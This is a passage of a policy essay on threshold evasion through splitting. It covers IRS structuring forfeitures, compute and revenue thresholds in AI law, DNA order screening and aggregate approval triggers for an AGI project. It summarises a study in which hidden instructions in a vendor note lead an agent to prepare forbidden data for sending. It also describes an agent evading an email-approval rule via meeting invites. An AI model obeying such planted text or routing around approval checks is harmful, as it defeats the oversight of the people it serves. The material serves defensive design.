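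## People with lawful money who were caught

The rules that professional launderers got around also caught farmers, shopkeepers and restaurant owners who had earned their cash lawfully. Most never faced a criminal charge. The government took their money through civil forfeiture, a court action that lets it take property tied to an offense without convicting the owner.

### How the government took the money

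A civil forfeiture case is formally against the property, so the named defendant may be a sum of money. Federal law allows the government to take any property involved in structuring. A shopkeeper who splits her cash deposits to avoid a bank report can therefore lose money she earned lawfully, unlike a thief who forfeits stolen cash.

The IRS handled many of these cases. Its usual procedure appears in the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the office that oversees the agency:

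1. An agent finds a pattern of deposits in bank records and describes it in a sworn statement. A judge, who hears only the government's side, decides whether there is probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis to believe that a crime occurred.
2. The agent takes the warrant to the bank and seizes the money. The owner usually learns of the investigation afterwards.
3. The government announces that it intends to keep the money. The owner can file a claim, which contests the case, or a petition, which concedes the splitting and asks for some of the money back. An owner who does neither loses everything.
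4. If the owner files a claim, prosecutors have 90 days to sue. They must then show that the money was *more likely than not* involved in structuring.

The government can win a civil case by showing that structuring was more likely than not, whereas a criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. The lower civil standard matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as deposit records often are. If the evidence against each of 100 owners showed a 60 percent chance of structuring, the government could win all 100 cases even though about 40 of the owners had broken no law.

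### Why owners settled

Few cases went to trial. In the 301 investigations the auditors reviewed, only one owner took the forfeiture case to judgment, and she won because the government had sued too late.

Settling often made financial sense, even for an owner with a good case. Suppose the government seizes $60,000 and offers to return half. The owner has a 70 percent chance of winning in court, and a lawyer would cost $25,000. Fighting is worth $17,000 on average (70 percent of $60,000, minus the lawyer's fee), so the owner should take the $30,000. If the government had to pay the lawyer whenever the owner won, fighting would be worth $34,500 and the owner should refuse the offer. A law passed in 2000 makes the government pay the fees of an owner who "substantially prevails", but prosecutors could often avoid this by dropping the case.

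Owners also had to consider the risk of prison. In at least 37 of the investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a settlement. The auditors couldn't tell whether prosecutors had raised criminal charges solely to win the civil case, a tactic some states' ethics rules forbid. Either way, an owner who has just heard that splitting deposits is a felony may settle rather than risk prosecution.

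### Carole Hinders and the Hirsch brothers

Carole Hinders owned Mrs. Lady's, a Mexican restaurant in Arnolds Park, Iowa, that took only cash and checks. In May 2013 the IRS seized $32,820.56 from its account. *United States of America v. $32,820.56 in United States Currency* (Colloton, 2016) reports that over about ten months the restaurant had deposited more than $315,000, never more than $10,000 at a time. Most deposits were between $5,000 and $9,500.

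Hinders admitted she kept deposits below $10,000. Her mother, who used to do the books, had told her that this would "avoid paperwork at the bank". An IRS task force officer said Hinders knew about the reporting requirement, but Hinders said she had been thinking of the bank's internal paperwork and didn't know that anything went to the government. If so, she was in much the same position as Baydoun, whose conviction was overturned because a teller had mentioned only a "form".

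No court decided who was right. The government moved to drop the case in December 2014, and Hinders got her money back on February 4, 2015, according to Midpage's *United States v. $32,820.56 in United States Currency* (2015). By then, according to a congressman at a hearing that month, she had closed the restaurant because she couldn't afford to keep it open.

Hinders then asked the government to pay her legal fees. The Eighth Circuit refused because the government had dropped the case but remained free to sue again, so she had not legally prevailed. The court reasoned that if dropping a sound case meant paying the owner's fees, prosecutors might continue the case and take the money. That is a fair concern, but the ruling also lets the government hold an owner's money for well over a year and then drop the case without paying her fees.

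Judge Erickson agreed with the result but called the government's early decisions "improvident". He pointed out that there would have been no case if Hinders had gone to the bank every day. Her deposits averaged about $1,000 a day, so daily visits would normally have produced no CTRs either.

The Hirsch brothers lost far more money and waited longer to get it back. They owned Bi-County Distributors, which supplied candy and snacks to convenience stores on Long Island, New York. On May 21, 2012, the government took $446,651.11 from their account (the figure is from Accounting Today's *Prosecutors Return $447,000 in IRS Civil Asset Forfeiture Case*). The government never charged them with a crime, and for more than two and a half years it didn't file a forfeiture case where they could contest the seizure.

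The brothers' lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture, say several banks had closed the brothers' accounts because customers with a lot of cash create regulatory trouble. The lawyers say the brothers responded, on an accountant's suggestion, by making fewer and smaller deposits and paying suppliers with the rest of the cash.

This explanation comes from the brothers' lawyers, and a prosecutor could have replied that sparing a bank regulatory trouble is close to sparing it a report. But the lawyers also say that when the brothers paid a supplier more than $10,000 in cash, they complied with a separate law requiring a report to Treasury. If so, they probably weren't trying to hide cash from the government.

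Jeff Hirsch told Congress that the brothers had hired forensic accountants, whose 40-page report found nothing wrong, and still couldn't get the money back. Suppliers kept the business running by extending credit. The brothers sued in October 2014, and on January 20, 2015, the government agreed to return all of the money.

### Other reasons for small deposits

Andrew Clyde, who owned a gun shop in Athens, Georgia, had insurance that covered cash lost outside the shop only up to $10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS apologizes for seizing bank accounts of small businesses* (2015). If he had carried $15,000 to the bank, $5,000 would have been uninsured. A careful owner with this policy would make repeated deposits just below $10,000, as a structurer would.

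Dairy farmer Randy Sowers's wife once brought $12,000 in festival takings to the bank, and the teller told her that a deposit below $10,000 would save filling out a form. She followed the advice. Sowers testified in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Protecting Small Businesses from IRS Abuse* (2015) that the government seized about $66,000 and kept $29,000 in a settlement. He said that prosecutors had become less willing to bargain after he spoke to a newspaper.

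The Sowers family's money was lawful, but they may still have broken the law, depending on what they knew about the form. Many other owners were in the same position.

### What the 2017 review found

The auditors started with 431 closed investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture mainly because of structuring. They drew a random sample of 306 and dropped five that didn't belong. In another 23, they couldn't tell where the money came from. That left 278:

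- In 252 investigations (91 percent), they found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had used it for one. Businesses accounted for 210 of these.
- In 26 investigations (9 percent), they found an illegal source or another illegal activity, such as drug dealing or bankruptcy fraud.

The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million although nobody had shown any offense other than the alleged structuring.

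The 91 percent figure probably overstates how many owners had nothing to hide. In most of the 231 investigations, the auditors saw no sign that agents had looked for a tax crime, and they thought many deposit patterns suggested tax avoidance. The sample also left out criminal forfeitures and about 200 open investigations, which may have involved more serious conduct. Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with the program's stated aim of dismantling criminal enterprises.

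Agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits to justify a seizure. The auditors could examine the grounds in 235 investigations. Someone had considered interviewing the owner beforehand in only six of them. In 68, the agent's list included cash transactions above $10,000, as in Dewey Taylor's case, which suggests that these owners weren't always trying to avoid a report.

The auditors also read the records of 229 interviews with owners.

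| What the interview record showed | Interviews (of 229) |
|---|---|
| The interview took place after the seizure | 210 |
| The agent advised the owner of rights such as the right to remain silent | 5 |
| The agent mentioned the seizure only at the end | 110 |
| The agent never mentioned the seizure | 60 |
| The owner knew that cash above $10,000 required some kind of form | 166 |
| The owner admitted deliberately staying below $10,000 | 166 |
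| The owner both knew and admitted this | 141 |
| The owner gave a reasonable business explanation, such as an insurance limit | 54 |

The 141 owners who knew about a form and admitted avoiding it had come close to confessing. But some may have misunderstood the form, as Hinders said she had, and most answered questions without being told they could stay silent. In 39 interviews, the owner acknowledged wanting to keep the transactions from the government.

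Owners gave 54 business explanations, but agents showed signs of considering or checking them in only 11 investigations. An agent could verify an insurance limit with one phone call. IRS procedures required agents to consider every realistic defense before the government kept the money.

Similar conduct also led to very different results. A car dealership that denied structuring lost all of the roughly $262,000 that agents seized. An owner in the same field office's area, who had apparently split $940,000 to avoid an audit, got back $450,000 of the $500,000 seized. The auditors concluded that outcomes depended more on how much risk an owner was willing to take than on the facts.

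### The government's defense

The IRS's main defense was that it had followed the law. Structuring is a crime even when the money is lawful, and at the time the forfeiture law made no exception for such money. The head of the agency's criminal investigators wrote in a reply to the auditors that the program "never violated the structuring laws", according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. A prosecutor and a judge had approved almost every seizure. Agents usually seized the money before interviewing the owner because a guilty owner, if warned, could move it.

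This answers the charge of lawlessness, but the judge's approval was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Before 2014 the judge needed only probable cause to believe that someone had structured deposits, and the pattern of deposits could establish that. The owner was not there to explain the insurance policy. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hits", in which investigators seized the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on to the next case.

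The IRS commissioner, John Koskinen, told Congress that nobody claimed the money in 60 percent of seizures, which he took as a sign that the owners were criminals. Some surely were, but the auditors also found owners with no sign of any other crime who lost all the seized money because they didn't respond. Someone with a small claim and a fear of prosecution has a good reason not to respond.

A stronger argument is that some cash businesses hide income from the tax authorities, and a CTR may be the only independent record of that income. Yet 39 owners admitted hiding transactions from the government, and agents referred only 12 of them to the division that audits small businesses. If unpaid tax was the concern, an audit would have been a better way to find it than taking money from the account.

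Critics suspected that the IRS made these seizures for the money. The government kept $57.5 million from seizures in civil structuring cases in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, and by September 2015 it had approved giving 44 percent of that to other agencies that had helped, mostly state and local ones. IRS Commissioner John Koskinen replied that the law forbids the IRS to judge its employees by the money they collect. But that rule doesn't remove an agency's incentive to seize money when its budget benefits. People who review orders to an AGI should not gain anything from finding a violation, such as the suspended official's powers or budget.

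### The reforms of 2014 to 2019

On October 17, 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money in structuring cases unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. IRS Commissioner John Koskinen said that practice had varied across the country and that some prosecutors and judges were already refusing such seizures. The Justice Department adopted similar restrictions in March 2015.

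Field offices took some time to adopt the change. In five of 28 investigations with seizures in fiscal year 2015, the auditors judged the government's actions inconsistent with the new policy. They found no evidence of compliance in three more, though the IRS disputed those three. Techdirt's *IRS Continuing To Pursue An Asset Forfeiture Case* (2015) describes the case of McLellan, a business owner whose banker had advised making the small deposits. When a congressman described a case like this one at the February 2015 hearing, Koskinen said it would violate the policy.

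Koskinen also conceded that a later commissioner could reverse the policy. Congress made it permanent with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31 Money and Finance*, as amended, the IRS may seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or someone split it to conceal another crime. The agency must try to find the owners and notify them within 30 days, unless a court grants an extension. Hinders and the Hirsch brothers never had a prompt hearing on whether there was probable cause. The Act now requires one, according to Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*.

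An AGI project that can suspend an official's access immediately should also have to hold a hearing quickly, because a suspension that lasts two years before anyone hears the official's explanation is a punishment.

The IRS also tried to undo some of the earlier forfeitures. From June 2016 it sent about 1,861 letters telling people how to ask for their money, and by the time of the 2017 review it had received 454 petitions. The auditors wanted it to return the money in the 231 cases without waiting for petitions, because people the government had accused of a felony might not want to contact it again. The IRS eventually returned more than $9.9 million to 174 owners, according to the Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes*. It couldn't decide every case itself, and 255 cases it had referred to the Justice Department were still waiting for a ruling in September 2017, according to Don't Mess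 With Taxes' *IRS civil asset forfeiture rules would be tightened* (2017).

The number of investigations in which the IRS made civil structuring seizures fell from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014 and 22 in 2015. The Institute for Justice, which sued to obtain the agency's database, found that structuring accounted for more than 25 percent of IRS seizures in 2012 and half a percent in 2019. Most of the drop came before the Act, so the policy change probably explains it better than the Act does. The figures don't show whether more launderers escaped as a result. Koskinen said that in some cases agents had uncovered more crime by investigating further instead of relying on a seizure.

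The Act's limits apply only to the IRS. Other federal agencies can still use the general power to take money involved in structuring, which was in the U.S. Code as of April 2026. Koskinen had named the Drug Enforcement Administration and the FBI among the agencies with their own power to seize property. Both belong to the Justice Department, so its 2015 policy covers them, but a future attorney general could withdraw that policy without asking Congress. An AGI charter should attach such protections to the power to suspend someone, so that they bind whichever office uses it.

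## Existing AI rules that add up compute, revenue or orders

Some AI rules already depend on totals that a company could divide. Most set a limit on compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. A developer could try to stay below the limit by dividing training into stages, or among several companies or cloud providers.

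| Rule | What it adds up | Over what period | Across whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks for cloud providers (proposed in 2023) | Computing operations a customer rents | No stated restart | One customer at one provider, with some sharing between providers |
| California's SB 53, compute test | The original training and later changes | The life of the model | One developer |
| California's SB 53, revenue test | Gross revenue | The preceding calendar year | The developer and its affiliates |
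| EU guidelines on general-purpose AI models | Nearly all compute that adds to the model's abilities | The life of the model | The provider and anyone working on its behalf |

None of these rules has a counterpart to the crime of structuring. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a developer that lied about how it trained a model, but it doesn't stop a developer from openly splitting up the training. Such a developer would be in much the same position as the man who paid a $20 debt with two $10 checks to avoid the tax.

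### Treating cloud providers like banks

Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies instead of building their own data centers. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government make these companies check their largest customers the way banks check theirs. A provider would verify who the customer is and who owns it, watch for changes in how it uses the chips, keep records, and report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government.

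The proposal also draws on how banking rules worked in practice. Banks largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports and to more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim therefore want real penalties for providers from the start, and rewards for whistleblowers. They date the crime of structuring to 2001, about 15 years too late, and don't propose a similar offense for cloud customers.

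Compute is in one way easier to count than cash. Cloud companies bill by the chip and the hour, so a provider can work out a customer's total without looking at its data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for the conversion:

*operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of that speed achieved*

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which is roughly 25,700 chips running for three months.

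But an ordinary business that kept 1,000 of these chips busy would reach 10^26 in about six and a half years. If the customer's total never resets, the rule will eventually cover every large, steady customer, much as a bank using a 90-day window flags the café. The provider could instead count each project separately, and the proposal sometimes refers to projects. But customers could then avoid the threshold by choosing where one project ends and the next begins.

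Egan and Heim expected some customers to try structuring, and they have a different answer for each method:

- **Several accounts at one provider.** The provider would have to detect this, probably with the fraud checks it already uses.
- **Several providers.** Providers would share information about customers. Antitrust law may restrict this between competitors, so the government would need to publish guidance or change the law. Providers could also use a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.
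- **Shell companies.** The proposal counted on company ownership reports, which FinCEN no longer requires from American companies.
- **Smaller sub-projects.** The government would watch how AI development changed in response to the rule and adapt.

Banks seem to make little use of their own permission to share information, which suggests that sharing is the weakest of these.

The main protection against splitting may be physical, because training a large model works best on thousands of chips joined by very fast connections. Four small clusters at four providers are a poor substitute for one big one. Customers also usually have to negotiate such large orders with a sales team. Egan and Heim therefore expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, and suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent for the few in between. But a developer that uses one model to write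 training examples for another can split that work across scattered chips, because each example can be produced independently.

The government had already started on a related rule. A 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities, to combat hacking. Commerce proposed a rule for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finalized it when the administration changed a year later.

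### Counting compute over the life of a model

A bank restarts its count of a customer's cash each business day. California and the European Union instead add up all the compute used to train a model, so a developer can't avoid the threshold just by waiting.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". Fine-tuning is extra training, usually on narrower material, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations in January and fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25 in October, it becomes a frontier model in October.

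The law is less clear when two developers divide the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a second company continues the training with another 6 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The law's duties apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. On a literal reading, neither company qualifies. But the definition also covers a person who "initiated the training", which might include a parent company that arranged for two subsidiaries to split the training.

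The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than this poses systemic risk, and it gives the provider extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission, a model's life begins with its main training run, and later work "by the provider or on behalf of the provider" belongs to the same model. This wording is close to the American cash rule's. A provider can't keep fine-tuning out of the total by hiring a contractor to do it or by renaming the improved version.

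The provider must also estimate the total before the main run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold.

A different test applies to an unrelated company that modifies the model. It normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this high threshold spares most companies that build on existing models.

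The one-third test leaves a gap just below 10^25. Suppose the original provider used 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the second company has added only 22 percent. It therefore probably isn't the provider of the modified model, and the first company is responsible only for the original. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification". They don't specify whether two modifications of 20 percent by the same company count as one of 40 percent, which is the kind of question the aggregation rule for cash exists to settle.

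A developer can also divide the work by moving some of it out of training. For example, it can use a great deal of compute to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate it, even for samples the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

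But the guidelines leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could therefore reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data. The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train the larger "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model could gain much of the benefit of a huge training run while its own total stayed small. If the same company made both, the Commission might still treat them as one model, since it mentions distillation as a reason for defining "model" broadly.

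The count is also approximate, because the guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reported 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25. A regulator may therefore be unable to tell whether a model near the threshold is above it, whereas a bank teller can tell whether a deposit is above $10,000.

These gaps are less serious in the EU because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, provided that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Like the duty to report suspicious activity, this power relies on judgment, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding designation by keeping its total low. But a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, which must still find out about the model. SB 53 gives no official a similar power.

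### Adding affiliates' revenue

SB 53 places the most duties on developers above a second threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

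An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, even through intermediaries. A corporation with $50 billion in revenue therefore can't avoid the law's heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that earns nothing. The cash rule, by contrast, doesn't add companies' transactions together just because they have the same owner.

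The law firm Steptoe thinks affiliates could include major investors (*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*). That would depend on whether the investor controls the developer, and control is harder to establish than the size of a stake. Several investors could also finance a developer together without any of them controlling it.

The affiliate rule can treat a small laboratory as large because a retail chain owns it. This seems acceptable, since the owner can pay for compliance. The time window is a bigger weakness. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, and it might have released several powerful models by then.

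The law adds up affiliates' revenue but has no provision for adding up their compute. Its drafters evidently expected companies to use subsidiaries to make their revenue look smaller, but companies could also divide training among them.

### Dangerous genes ordered in pieces

Companies that make DNA to order face a splitting problem closer to the one in AGI approvals, because the risk depends on what the pieces form together rather than how much they add up to. A customer could order parts of a dangerous virus from several suppliers, none of which would see the whole sequence.

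On November 5, 2026, the US government issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The requirements, which used to be voluntary, will take effect in stages over 340 days.

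The policy requires screening only for DNA sequences at least 50 base pairs long. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but pointed out that someone could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. This method exploits two of the gaps also found in the cash rule, by keeping each piece below the threshold and by splitting the order among suppliers. Screening each order more carefully would help with the first gap but not much with the second, which would require someone to compare orders across suppliers.

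Such a comparison would have an advantage over adding up cash, because a computer can check whether a set of pieces fits together into a sequence already known to be dangerous without knowing what the customer intended. But someone reviewing orders to an AGI would seldom have a list of dangerous combinations to compare them with. Suppliers may also be reluctant to share their customers' orders, since the orders can reveal unpublished research.

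The policy also leaves out customers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should cover them and says the text for doing so already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the American effort with those of the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell in the United States, even without a treaty. Wider adoption would leave fewer suppliers that don't screen, but each supplier could still check only its own orders.

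The biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) also lists "strategic ambiguity" as a goal, meaning that an attacker can't easily learn which suppliers might let an order through. Banks keep their alert thresholds secret for the same reason. This goal may conflict with a system of approved suppliers, because researchers need to know who is approved, and anyone with that list can work out who isn't.

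### Thresholds that drift

Inflation has pushed more and more ordinary transactions above the $10,000 cash threshold. Better algorithms have the opposite effect on a compute threshold, because a model with the same abilities takes fewer operations to train and can fall below the threshold.

Algorithmic progress shifts a compute threshold much faster than inflation shifts a cash threshold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates. One is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and the others put the improvement at about threefold and fourfold a year. At threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would need about a quarter as many by December 2026. The cash threshold took 51 years to lose a little more than six-sevenths of its value. Algorithms improving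 threefold a year would shift a compute threshold by as large a factor in less than two years.

More spending on compute has the opposite effect. Egan and Heim expected training runs to keep growing, so that more developers would pass a fixed threshold. At Anthropic, efficiency seems to have mattered more. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4 that most Claude models released that year were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

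Most of these models therefore seem to fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, less than a year after the law took effect. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of its largest models, but the law would not require it to publish a transparency report for the smaller ones. There is no sign that it kept them small to avoid the law, but a threshold can stop working even when no one is trying to evade it.

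It is also harder to notice a compute threshold becoming looser than it was to notice the cash threshold becoming stricter. Banks complained about the stricter cash threshold, but companies have no reason to complain about a looser compute threshold because it leaves them with less to do.

Lowering the threshold regularly is the obvious remedy, but it would affect more ordinary users. If the cloud threshold fell from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25, the business with 1,000 chips would reach it in about 1.5 years instead of 6.5. backslashN worries that international agreements could have a similar problem, because many proposals depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and smaller clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

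Someone also needs the authority to change the threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but an amendment removed this power, according to the California Assembly. Having the authority may not be enough, since Treasury can raise the cash threshold but has never done so.

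Another option is to measure the model instead of the work that went into it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer couldn't avoid such a limit by dividing the training among companies or clouds, because the finished model has the same loss however many parties trained it. Better algorithms wouldn't weaken the limit either, because they would lower the loss. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A developer could stay within the limit during pretraining and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable.

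## Designing an aggregate trigger for AGI approvals

Several published plans would require more than one person to approve important uses of government AI, but none appears to include a rule for adding up orders that each stay below a threshold. Anyone designing an aggregate trigger therefore has to borrow from other fields. The design below is untested and inferred mostly from the cash rules.

### What published plans ask for

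*AI-enabled coups* offers two ways to keep one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons for a coup. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group, so that a general could use a large force only through them. Alternatively, any order to a large group could require approval from several people, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. For AI research, projects that use a lot of computing power could require approval from more people.

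A researcher could evade the rule on computing power by presenting one large project as several small ones. The report also warns that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions. It recommends that AI projects log what people do and later compare it with their official duties. This comparison could expose a pattern afterwards, but it wouldn't delay the order that completes it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board with legal authority from Congress to decide whether the project may train a model at a new level of computing power or use a model internally for specified kinds of research. Decisions that might be irreversible would need a supermajority. The plan allows for many smaller training runs at once but concentrates oversight on the largest model. It also limits the board, as far as possible, to technical safety. The board might therefore have no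 say if an official ordered 200,000 profiles of residents, because the official would be misusing a model that works properly.

Proposals for today's AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) also tend to treat each action separately. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025), for example, would require several qualified people to approve any action above a risk threshold.

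*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to an aggregate trigger. In its example, a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but sending the file would do what the user had forbidden. The researchers call this a cumulative authorization failure. They study single tasks, not officials who place orders over several months, but their method helps with orders that have no common unit.

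### What to count

Requiring human approval for every action would not work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and that people who face too many requests start approving them by reflex. Requiring approval only above a threshold avoids this, but the threshold needs a unit of measurement.

Suppose a charter requires approval to deploy more than 1,000 AI agents in government systems. Agents are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of power. *AI-enabled coups* predicts that future systems could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, so an official could gain a great deal of power without needing approval by replacing 900 agents with 900 faster ones. The count also gives an agent that summarizes weather reports the same weight as one that can change the payroll.

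A better trigger would count agents by what they can do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rule that requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside the organization. The agent can avoid the rule by inviting an outsider to a meeting, which also sends that person a message. The paper's proposed solution is to require approval for any action that sends information outside the organization, whichever tool the agent uses. A charter could similarly count only agents that can change personnel records, read private files or control weapons. It would have to count an agent already in use as soon as someone gave it one of those powers.

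With several units, an official could stay just below each threshold. Suppose the charter allows 1,000 agents and 10,000 profiles without approval. An official with 700 agents and 5,000 profiles has exceeded neither limit. The charter could instead add up the shares of each allowance and require approval when

*a / 1,000 + p / 10,000 > 1*,

where *a* is the number of agents and *p* the number of profiles. Here the sum is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the official needs approval. This makes sense if the agents will act on the profiles, but an agency that uses 60 percent of two unrelated allowances would need approval too. The formula should therefore cover only orders that have some connection, such as shared data.

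For the many orders that have no amount, the monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built may be more useful, because it records what each file came from. A new file inherits the history of every file the agent read to make it, even if the agent used only part of them. Suppose an official asks for a list of employees who would resist an unlawful instruction, and a month later asks for dismissal letters. If the letters draw on the list, the software can connect the two orders. But the official could read the list and type in the names by hand, which would break the trail much as handing over cash does.

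In tests on email, document and purchasing tasks, the software detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of attacks in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 43.3 percent to 5 percent. However, the software compared each action with a stated restriction, such as "summary totals only". A charter can't list every harmful combination in advance, so people would still have to judge many of the connections the software found.

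### How long to count

The table applies three tests to the limit of 1,000 agents. The first checks each order alone, the second adds up orders over any 30-day period, and the third counts the agents running at one time.

| What the official orders | Each order | 30-day total | Number running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 agents, four times in one week | Missed | Caught at 1,200 | Caught at 1,200 |
| 400 agents every 16 days, all kept running | Missed | Missed, never above 800 | Caught on day 32, at 1,200 |
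| 600 agents for one day, then 600 new ones the next day | Missed | Caught at 1,200 | Missed, never above 600 |
| 600 agents for one day, repeated every 31 days | Missed | Missed, never above 600 | Missed, never above 600 |

In the second row, the official places orders on days 0, 16 and 32. No 30-day period contains all three, so the 30-day total never exceeds 800, yet 1,200 agents are running by day 32. A 40-day window would catch this, but the official could evade it by waiting longer between orders. Under the 30-day test alone, an official could add 1,000 agents every 30 days and have 12,000 running by day 330.

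A limit on the number of agents running at once has no time window, so an official can't get around it by waiting. But it misses the official in the third row, who shuts down one group of agents before starting the next, so a charter should use both limits. The official in the last row would still stay within both, and only someone who noticed that each group continued the previous group's work could catch him or her.

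Some results outlast the agents that produced them. To avoid the trigger, an official could copy 8,000 profiles to another system, delete the originals and order 8,000 more. For profiles, dismissals and other results that are hard to undo, the charter could count the total over the life of the project, as California's law does for the computing power used to train a model. Ordinary work would eventually reach any fixed lifetime limit, so the approving bodies would need to raise the limit periodically.

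The charter also has to settle what an approval does to the count. If each approval reset it to zero, an official who got consent for 1,200 agents could then add 1,000 more without asking. It would be safer to approve a ceiling and hold any order for which

*N + n > C*,

where *N* is the number of agents running, *n* is the number in the new order and *C* is the ceiling. *C* starts at 1,000. If the approving bodies consent to 1,200, *C* becomes 1,200 and the next agent needs approval. They could allow some room for growth to avoid constant requests. They should also consider all 1,200 agents and not just the last 300, because the first 900 are part of the same deployment.

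### Whose orders to add together

If the log totals orders only by the person who placed them, an official can stay under the threshold by having a dozen subordinates place them instead. But if each official's total also includes all their subordinates' orders, the head of government will pass almost any threshold almost immediately. The cash-reporting rule offers little guidance on this problem because bank customers don't form a hierarchy.

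An aggregate trigger could use several running totals, as banks do for the person at the counter and the person who benefits from the transaction. Each order could count towards the person who placed it, the person who asked for it and the system that receives the results. If 25 clerks each order 8,000 profiles for the same database, the database's total will reach 200,000 even if nobody admits to instructing them. A whole department could have a higher threshold than a single office, so that ordinary growth in ten offices doesn't look like one scheme.

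Dividing work among people can also be a safeguard, because any of them may refuse. Forethought points to South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. But people can refuse only what they know about. A clerk who orders 8,000 profiles may not know that 24 other clerks are doing the same, so the ordering software should show each clerk the running total for all 25.

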